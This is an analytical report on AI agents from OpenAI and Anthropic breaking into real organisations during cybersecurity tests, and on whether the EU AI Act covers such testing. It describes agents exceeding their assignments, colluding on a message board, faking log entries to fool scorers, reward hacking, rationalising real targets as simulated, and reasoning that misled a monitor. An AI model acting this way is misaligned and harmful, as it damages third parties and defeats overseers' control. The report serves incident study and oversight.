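METR and OpenAI agree that many agents recognised they were going beyond their assignment. METR says the agents joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. OpenAI attributes the improvised communication to its own training, which had rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

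OpenAI also emphasises the agents that refused. It quotes one that called the break-in "clearly unethical" and others that objected to particular tactics. It doesn't say how many refused, but METR's figures suggest that refusals were rare among the agents on the board.

The test made cheating more likely. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30 to 40% of the targets are impossible to exploit with the intended weakness. OpenAI's 198 unsolved tasks are only 22% of the total, which is lower than that estimate would suggest, possibly because OpenAI's scorer accepted a flag obtained by any route. That would have let models pass some tasks that can't be solved as intended.

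Training had already encouraged similar behaviour. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed one of the prototype's training runs and found that this kind of probing had become more frequent as the run went on.

METR and OpenAI also disagree about concealment. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. The cases it saw were small tests, and the agents' reasoning about them mentioned fooling the automated scorer but never fooling people. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the manipulation OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records or different runs. Still, someone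 who read only OpenAI's report would assume that the transcripts were reliable throughout, which matters if the AI Office wants to use them to establish what happened. METR adds that an agent's preparations for faking an entry remained visible in its transcript.

### The warning signs from late May

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and getting onto the internet without permission. That month, agents in training runs that did have internet access also used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

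On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the store failed on 4 July, responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights. They took it offline, closed the routes they knew about and told its developer, JFrog, about the flaw. Cybersecurity testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

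OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant for agents to be communicating. It also says this kind of behaviour did not clearly fit its categories for safety or security incidents, and that dealing with it required expertise from several teams. The company already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these evaluations.

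This explains why the leaders lacked information that others in the company had. It explains the decision of 27 June less well, because the responders who investigated that alert had identified both the test and the message board. A critic quoted in IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) argued that OpenAI's security team clearly knew that agents were exploiting the package store, yet failed to add monitoring that would detect further attempts. This criticism holds only for monitoring, because OpenAI did tighten access to the store in early July.

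OpenAI's August technical report says that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. Its August summary says "should have", which comes closer to admitting a mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted the technical report's wording. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so it cannot settle how serious the mistake was.

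### What the authorities heard

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement by 16 July. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. In its public accounts, OpenAI describes its contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog and the owners of affected accounts, but mentions no report to the police or a regulator.

Besides its talks with the Commission, OpenAI filed a serious incident report under the AI Act, according to Hennis (2026). Hennis reported the filing on 8 September in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, an article on the website of a firm that sells AI compliance training. Hennis doubted that the Act required the report, but Herbosch (2026) argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable.

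According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had filed no formal report about another matter, the "RubyGems" incident, but that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. RubyGems is a package system for the programming language Ruby. The incident was probably separate from the 13 July attack involving a Ruby package that OpenAI's technical report mentions, because that attack targeted OpenAI's own package store and Euractiv called the RubyGems incident recently discovered. If they were the same event, the spokesperson's statement would be hard to reconcile with Hennis's account.

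By mid-October, Bot Mutiny's tracker of incidents involving OpenAI's agents also listed access to a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI did not mention this incident in its August accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, so the two were probably unrelated.

### Hugging Face's demands

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that accompanied the first disclosure. On 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, he publicly demanded that the company release the agents' full records for researchers to study and provide $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* explains that he wanted computing capacity for the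 Hugging Face community to use, not cash.

OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either demand when TechSpot reported on them shortly afterwards. TechSpot noted that releasing the records would probably expose details of OpenAI's systems. The records also contain working attacks, so OpenAI would have to edit them before publishing them.

The lack of detail from OpenAI was a common complaint at the time. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's long timeline with OpenAI's brief update of 28 July.

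In August, OpenAI partly met the first demand by publishing its technical report and letting METR examine the transcripts. But it allowed METR to quote only thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, far short of releasing the full records. The August documents do not mention the $100 million. OpenAI did give Hugging Face's security staff access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders, which should help with the filter problem they faced during the attack.

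Delangue made two demands, but TechSpot reported that he was not suing. By 19 October, however, Bot Mutiny's tracker included an entry for "the Hugging Face lawsuit". The label doesn't identify the parties, so Hugging Face may have changed its mind, or someone else may have sued over the break-in.

### What OpenAI changed in its testing

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs on 19 July and had blocked the test entirely by the next day. It also removed the package store from the research environment. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. OpenAI encrypted the prototype and barred its researchers from using it.

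The documents of 26 August describe longer-term changes, some of which were then unfinished. OpenAI now required high-risk code written by models to run in separate virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network controls. Agents in such tests were to have no route to the internet, even through another service. OpenAI intended these changes to ensure that a single flaw, like those in the package store, would no longer be enough for an agent to get out.

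OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, the on-call staff had let the test continue. The company was also writing rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

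OpenAI was also changing how it trains its models. It was expanding its use of graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken or impossible task and stopping or asking for clarification. It was also building exercises to teach agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, such as a stranger's post on an improvised message board. To make time for this work, OpenAI paused part of the training of models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August, and Axios reported that the company had delayed the release of its next model, Astra.

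OpenAI offers some early evidence that its safeguards help. In a new evaluation, the models could be more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure outside their task when they ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. This is encouraging because a test can tell an agent to stay within bounds and still measure its hacking ability. But the ExploitGym agents had already been told to use only the specified weakness, and they put enormous effort into getting around that instruction. Instructions can make an escape less likely, but OpenAI still needs the network barriers for when an agent ignores them.

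The company also says that its August monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors' ability to spot this type of behaviour knowing what had happened, so the result is weaker evidence that they would catch a new type. At the end of August, a person still had to respond to the most serious alerts, and OpenAI described fully automatic shutdown as a goal.

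## How Anthropic's Claude reached outside organisations during tests

Anthropic discovered the break-ins by Claude, its family of AI models, after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted it to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing the logs of past cybersecurity evaluations to see whether any agent had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. It found the first suspicious logs that day and suspended all its cybersecurity evaluations. By the next day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes them. Some accounts date Anthropic's disclosure to 31 July, when news stories such as PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) appeared.

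### Six runs out of 141,006

The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of them, or about 0.004%, Claude broke into the systems of outside organisations.

Such a low rate is weak evidence that Claude is cautious, because most runs probably never gave it occasion to go outside the test. A run counted if Claude could have got online, whether or not it did, and an agent that finds what it needs inside the test has no reason to look elsewhere. The rate was much higher in the UK AI Security Institute's July test, which deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%.

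Developers also repeat these tests so often that rare events become likely. At a rate of one intrusion per 23,501 runs, 100,000 runs would produce about four. And a single run can do a lot of damage. One of the six put malicious software on 15 outside machines.

### An open connection

All the incidents happened in tests that Irregular, a security firm, had built for Anthropic. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises with fictional scenarios, in which the model has to retrieve a flag from a target machine, much as in ExploitGym. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

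The first of those statements was true of the intended targets, but the second was wrong because the machines had a live internet connection. Anthropic says that neither company knew this until the July review. As in OpenAI's test, the filters against hacking requests were off, though Claude had received its usual safety training. In each run, one agent worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours.

Claude did not have to break through anything to reach outside organisations, but the incidents were still containment failures. Stanciuc wrote that agents at both companies "broke out" of their test environments, which is true only of OpenAI's agents.

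The companies have not fully explained how the connection came to be open. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its partner, a description that Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) repeated. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available". But it also argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test, and promises a clearer process for agreeing each test's set-up with customers. Perhaps Irregular's engineers had a reason to allow some connections and Anthropic assumed there were none, though neither company says this.

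### Claude Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name

Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a single victim. In the test, the model had to find the name of a particular user of a chat application at a made-up company. Irregular had checked the company's name and believed nobody used it, but it matched a real, little-known web domain.

In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the intended target without finding the flag. It then searched for anything else belonging to the company, found the real company's web application, and broke in. It downloaded the email addresses of all the users, 433 by its own count, and read their data. It also deleted an account and retrieved chat histories, and it lost access only when the server stopped responding. In its July post, Anthropic reported stolen credentials and access to several hundred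 rows of live data, which it called the most serious impact of the three incidents. It did not mention the deleted account until its longer study of 9 September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Opus 4.7 noted in its reasoning that the site was real. It went ahead because the site had the right name and was reachable from the exercise network, which it took to mean that the site was part of the exercise. Anthropic later paused copies of the run at various points and questioned the model. 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that it had none.

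Anthropic also used resampling, which meant editing the log and letting the model continue from the edited version. Without edits, Opus 4.7 interacted with the real site in about 69% of continuations. Adding a registration record that showed the business was years old made almost no difference. When a notice on the site said access was forbidden, the figure fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those continuations the model only read the site. A direct note from the operator reduced the figure to zero. Opus 4.7 would therefore probably have left the company alone if its instructions had told it to attack only the test machines.

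Models other than Anthropic's also attacked this company. Opus 4.7 found user accounts that looked left over from other capture-the-flag attempts, and Anthropic suspected that other AI agents had created them. Irregular confirms that the incident involved "a few" of its customers, which it does not name, and that different models mistook the domain for part of the challenge. One model went on to another website with a similar name and found publicly posted login details. Irregular says the domain lacked several common security practices, so it was easy for most advanced models to break into.

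### Claude Mythos 5 and the malicious package

In the second incident, one run of Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The task was to hack a fictional company. A document in the exercise suggested that the company's systems would install a certain package, so Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious package under that name.

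Most of the run's nearly 1,900 actions went into getting an account on PyPI. Mythos 5 looked for a phone number to register with and tried to get money to pay for one, including by searching for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found another way to register. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it before PyPI's security systems removed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. One vendor's scanner exposed its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that vendor's live database. The model was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time.

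Whether Mythos 5 "knew" the registry was real is much harder to settle than for Opus 4.7. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the conclusion that it was in a simulation, partly because it did not recognise the certificates that secured its connections and because the systems' clocks showed 2026, a date it judged to be staged. When the scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

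To see how reasonable this was, Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run individually to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the original model clearly read the evidence that way in only 1% of its actions. Some of the gap comes from the method, because researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real and did not ask the original. But that does not explain why the original described the evidence as part of a simulation in 72% of its actions.

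Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Researchers added signs that the registry was genuine at the point where the model was about to commit to the attack. The share of continuations in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of continuations. It gave up its original route only when the log included an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of continuations.

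Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions in which Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, these tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

### The research model that stopped

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. While it was working on its assigned target, the test environment automatically shut down the target machine because of a configured 24-hour limit. The model then searched for its target and ended up on the internet.

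Unlike Mythos 5, it ran tests to find out whether this internet was real, and concluded that it was inside a complete replica. It then scanned roughly 9,000 addresses, assumed that the machines neighbouring its target had been set up for other contestants, and tried to get into several. It got into one company's system, downloaded the company's files and installed a remote-control program. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack without anybody telling it to.

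In July, Anthropic presented this as the behaviour it most wanted to see, and noted that only the most recent of the three models had shown it. But when researchers replayed the run from the moment of recognition for the September study, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping at every step could still make an eventual stop likely, but it does not know whether the chances accumulate in this way.

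A simple change to the instructions had a much larger effect. Researchers gave the model a command for ending a task it could not complete, and told it there would be no penalty for using the command. It then always quit within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

### Who had noticed

Anthropic informed Irregular and contacted the three organisations on 27 July, four days after the review began. The two it reached had not detected the intrusions, and the third is not known to have done so either. When Anthropic published its post, it was still trying to reach the third and did not identify the other two. By September it had notified everyone affected.

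PyPI's security systems caught the malicious package, but no public account suggests that anybody traced it to Anthropic. The earliest of the three incidents happened in April, so about three months passed before either Anthropic or Irregular found out about it. Anthropic conceded in its July post that both companies could have checked the connections before the tests, watched the logs as they came in, or reviewed them more thoroughly afterwards.

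Irregular says that last step is hard because the logs of a hacking test are full of activity that looks suspicious but is legitimate in the test, and ordinary monitoring software flags most of it. The intrusions happened in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations, usually hundreds of steps into a run.

### The fourth incident

The July review, which relied on an AI-driven search, missed a set of logs from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found these logs in August while collecting material for METR, the research group that also investigated OpenAI's agents. They recorded a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January 2026.

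This model had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's testing software. The model tried seven more times to end the task. Between attempts, it explored its surroundings and found the same route to the internet that the research model would later use. It gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, then collected more credentials, changed settings to make access easier, and read personal information about one individual. The run ended when the model used up its computing allowance.

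The model considered that the machines might belong to someone outside the exercise in only 1% of its reasoning passages from this run, and it didn't ask in any of them whether it had permission to attack. Anthropic is still less worried about this incident than about the other three, mainly because the model kept trying to stop. Anthropic has studied this run in less depth because it found it later.

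The discovery brought the total to seven runs, in which Claude had broken into at least four organisations. It also moved the first known intrusion back from April to January, so the faulty set-up had gone unnoticed for about six months. The seventh run can't simply be added to the earlier calculation, because it was not among the 141,006 runs. It also weakens the July account, which treated the open connection as the main operational failure, because in this run Anthropic's software had also taken away the model's way out.

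Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million logs, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan found signs of internet access in 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Anthropic already knew about all four, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the impression that it needed this search to find them. The wider search is useful mostly as evidence that there are no others as serious, and that evidence depends on Claude's ability to recognise misconduct in logs of its own behaviour.

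### Where the victims are

No affected organisation is publicly known to be in the EU. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular names the victims or their countries in its accounts, and Anthropic said in July that it could not release more logs without exposing the victims. No one has published the locations of the vendors whose 15 systems installed the malicious package, or of the 433 users whose addresses Opus 4.7 downloaded. Any of these organisations or users could be European. The Commission had reportedly asked about this, and Anthropic should be able to answer for the organisations it has contacted.

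### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that Claude had been told it had no internet access, and so "arguably reasonably" mistook real systems for simulated ones. By 31 August the company was also describing two alignment problems, and in September it withdrew much of its original argument. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

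The first of the two problems is biased reasoning, where a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it carry on. The second is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described milder cases of both in earlier models. It found no sign that Claude pursued goals of its own, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. It still regards the open connection as the immediate cause, and believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

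The revised explanation fits the evidence better. A false belief about the internet could partly explain Mythos 5's behaviour, but not that of Opus 4.7, which had identified its target as real. Anthropic's mistaken instructions did contribute, because they gave the models false information about their surroundings, and a model that later finds contradictory evidence has to choose between the instructions and the evidence.

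Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. It is now "reasonably confident", however, that it was a mistake to leave out exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The company had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with these exercises and one without. Staff suspected that the exercises made the model lazy. They found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic chose that one although it scored slightly worse on alignment tests. In a later experiment, a version of Mythos 5 trained with more of the exercises showed less biased reasoning.

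The July post also cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond better to signs that a target is real. Anthropic has since run two simulated tests on eight models. The first used a capture-the-flag task that had no solution within the permitted scope. Researchers counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system. The second used coding tasks that a model could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its sandbox.

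| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking task | Attempt to leave the sandbox in coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic emphasises that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do much better than Mythos 5. In the hacking task, however, they do no better than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 itself caused one of the four incidents, and an early version of Opus 4.6 caused another. The coding tasks show clearer progress. (Anthropic's text names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox, but its own figure for Sonnet 4.6 is higher.)

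These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the AI system running the tests tries to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true in these tests.

### Remedies

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused, for several weeks, higher-risk parts of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. Most of this work had resumed by the end of August.

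An automated monitor now watches Anthropic's internal tests as they run. If a model tries aggressively to escape its environment, or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its riskiest tests to more strongly isolated environments. Before the incidents, it had generally reviewed only a sample of logs after tests finished. The company admits that its security drive earlier in the year overlooked tests run by outside firms.

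Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and evaluators should verify this before every evaluation. They should first let the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task can be solved. The instructions should specify what the model may attack, and should phrase limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). A person or an automated system should monitor the entire run.

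These practices match the known causes well. Two of the four runs or groups of runs went wrong after the model lost its target, and a third went wrong after the model had spent a long time failing to find the flag. The change of wording matters because a model given a false description may explain away whatever contradicts it, whereas an order still applies if the network turns out to be open.

Anthropic's own experiments show that an instruction can quickly become less effective. When researchers reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted targets immediately before a harmful step, it stopped 90% of the time. When three turns of its own activity separated the reminder from the harmful step, it stopped only 40% of the time. In a run of more than a thousand actions, an instruction given at the start may need to be repeated or backed by a network barrier.

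Anthropic tested several monitors on the logs of the first three incidents. The new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three incidents. A monitor that reviews logs afterwards flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claims that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. When researchers removed the model's reasoning from the log, the rate rose to about 50%. Anthropic says it is making this monitor less susceptible to such claims and is running an additional one in the meantime.

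### Outside scrutiny

Willison (2026) considered the three incidents similar to OpenAI's but less impressive, and wrote on the day of the first disclosure that this was "turning into something of a pattern". Irregular does not think the incident with the shared company name reveals anything notable about any particular model's behaviour, since most advanced models can now carry out break-ins of this kind. This is a fair point about the models' ability, but it is less convincing about their behaviour, because the models in Anthropic's experiments reacted very differently to the same situations. Irregular also has an interest in the incident looking unremarkable.

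Irregular also traces the problem to a single test scenario, while Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular may be referring only to the shared name, since its post deals mainly with that.

METR made a broader criticism in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing and no conclusion changed. The monitor that Mythos 5's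 reasoning had misled was part of the system described in that risk report, which supports METR's doubts.

Anthropic has let METR investigate the four incidents separately, so that outsiders don't have to rely on the company's own account. The agreement Anthropic announced in September gives METR access to logs from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic has also published a redacted log of the Mythos 5 run, the most serious case, so other researchers can check its interpretation.

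## Whether the AI Act covers models that are still being tested

The AI Act does not apply to tests that a company runs before putting a model on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into outside organisations during tests, so both companies may have a defence regardless of how they answer the AI Office. That defence is limited because at least one of the models involved was already on sale.

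The dispute matters partly because US law offers little alternative. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, but that the AI Act might. The answer also matters to Google, which said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

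### The text of the Act

Article 2(1) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. A company places a model on the market when it first supplies the model there for distribution or use as part of a commercial activity, even if it charges nothing. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current wording, including the changes lawmakers made in July 2026.

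Article 2(6) excludes from the Act models that are built and put into use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model that a university trains only to study how models learn would qualify. The word "sole" makes the exclusion narrow, since a model that also serves a commercial product has another purpose.

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its first use in the EU or starts using its own system there. Other EU law still applies to the excluded activities, and the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

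Article 3(63) has nearly the same effect because its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Even an extremely capable model may therefore fall outside the definition while it is still being developed, and the duties for general-purpose AI models would then not apply to it.

Under recital 97, those duties apply once the model is on the market. A model also counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into one of the provider's own AI systems and puts that system into service, even if the model is never released separately. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU regulation, which courts use to interpret the articles but not to override them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary on AI that companies use only in-house,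 analyses this recital.

Article 55 seems to apply before a model is released. It requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of those models. A company can hardly assess the risks of developing a model if it starts only at release, so the wording suggests that lawmakers expected some of this work earlier.

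### The lawyers' case

Bot Mutiny quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, as telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Scannell considers it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, although one could argue that an agent loose on the internet has left the development stage.

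The definitions support him. "Placing on the market" and "putting into service" both describe deliberate acts by a company, such as supplying a product to customers. OpenAI did not supply its research prototype to Hugging Face in any ordinary sense. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" built around these concepts, and that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office's powers extend to unreleased models.

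*Recital 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists supporting innovation and respecting the freedom of science among lawmakers' reasons for the exclusion. It also extends the exclusion to product-oriented research and testing before release, so OpenAI and Anthropic don't lose the protection of Article 2(8) merely because they are businesses.

Scannell added that the law "never envisaged" agents escaping during tests. This is consistent with the date of the Act's most recent amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is 8 July, three days before OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's servers. Lawmakers therefore can't have considered this incident and decided to leave it out. But Article 2(8) still has no exception for escapes, and a company can fairly argue that only lawmakers can add one.

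### The Commission's case

An unnamed Commission official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official said the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the test environment and then affects the EU market, "as was the case for Hugging Face". According to Euronews, the Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison is reasonable as a policy point, because Hugging Face had the same damage to repair whether OpenAI's agents came from a test or a commercial product. But the official, as quoted, cited no provision under which an escape ends the exclusion, and it is hard to find one. The phrase "impact on the EU market" resembles the Act's definition of systemic risk, but that definition determines which risks a provider must manage once the Act applies to it, not whether the Act applies.

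Article 2(1)(c) may be more useful to the Commission. It extends the Act to non-EU providers of AI systems whose output people use in the EU. An agent's commands running on a European server are arguably output, though it would be odd to say the victim "used" them. Another difficulty is that the provision concerns AI systems, while Article 55 binds providers of models. Article 2(8) could still exclude the test.

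The Commission told Soares, more broadly, that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks apply throughout a model's life, from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement. It had already taken this position in its 2025 guidelines for model providers. According to a summary by the marketing news site PPC Land, the guidelines count everything a provider does to develop a model after pre-training as part of the same model's lifecycle. The law firm Freshfields relates this idea to recitals 114 and 115, which call for risk assessment and cybersecurity throughout the lifecycle.

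A duty that begins with pre-training is difficult to reconcile with a promise not to enforce during testing. One way to reconcile them is to let the AI Office wait until a company puts a model on the market, then examine how the company managed the model's risks from the start, including in tests before release. This interpretation gives the word "development" in Article 55 some effect, but it would not let the Commission examine tests of models that never reach the market.

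On 6 December, Stanciuc relayed another argument from Bloomberg's sources. They said that although the Act exempts research, the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems stronger than the official's argument because it relies on the wording of Article 55 and doesn't depend on treating an escape as a release.

Under this argument, what each company knew and did beforehand also matters. The AI Office could ask OpenAI why agents that had reached the internet in May could do so again in July. It could ask Anthropic why nobody had checked whether the test machines were online. Lawyers would probably answer that Article 55 can't extend the Act beyond the limits set by Article 2. The argument is therefore safest where a company was testing a model it already sold.

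Brando Benifei, the member of the European Parliament who led negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office already has the powers it needs. But he mentioned restrictions and recalls for dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which is the condition the lawyers emphasise.

### Models that were already on the market

Article 2(8) excludes testing from the AI Act only until the model is placed on the EU market. Later tests of the same model are not excluded, so each company's position depends on which of its models did what in the incidents, and whether those models were already on the EU market.

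| Model | Part in the incidents | Market status at the time | Does the testing exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research prototype | About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI never intended to release it | Probably |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | About 5% of those agents | Already on sale | Probably not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Four runs against one company | Released on 16 April 2026 | Depends on the date of each run |
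| Claude Mythos 5 | One run, with a malicious package | Depends on when Anthropic first supplied it in the EU | Uncertain |
| Anthropic's internal research model | One run | Internal | Probably |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | One run in January 2026 | Apparently before release | Probably |

OpenAI's defence is weakest on GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming the company sold it in the EU. The model's filters are additional safeguards around it, and removing them for a test doesn't obviously turn it into a different, unreleased model, although OpenAI could argue that customers never get the model without them. The small percentage attributed to Sol is also a weak defence, because Article 55 concerns how OpenAI managed this model's risks, even if the prototype did most of the damage.

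If OpenAI built the prototype from the same pre-training run as GPT-5.6 Sol, the Commission could also use its guidelines to argue that both belong to one model's lifecycle. The AI Office would need to ask OpenAI how the two were related.

The dates matter more for Anthropic. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, says Opus 4.7 was released on 16 April. The earliest of the first three incidents happened that month, and Opus 4.7 is the oldest of the three models involved, so some of its runs may have come before the release and others after. Anthropic has a good case that the Act did not yet cover the model during any runs before the release. Its case is stronger for the internal research model, which sounds much like OpenAI's prototype. Even a limited release of Mythos 5 could matter, because the definition requires only commercial supply, not general availability.

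Pistillo argues that the Act could cover some unreleased models. AI companies usually give their staff a model as part of a system with tools, such as an AI agent. If staff in the EU use such a system for their own work, the company may have put it into service there. Under recital 97, the model would then count as placed on the market. Pistillo cites Anthropic documents that describe wide internal use of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before their release, so both models could have come under the Act before they were released.

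This argument works only if somebody used the system in the EU for its intended purpose. Only a few OpenAI employees used the prototype, and if they all worked in the US, it probably fails. Recital 97 also exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo concludes that whether the Act applies to in-house AI remains an open question.

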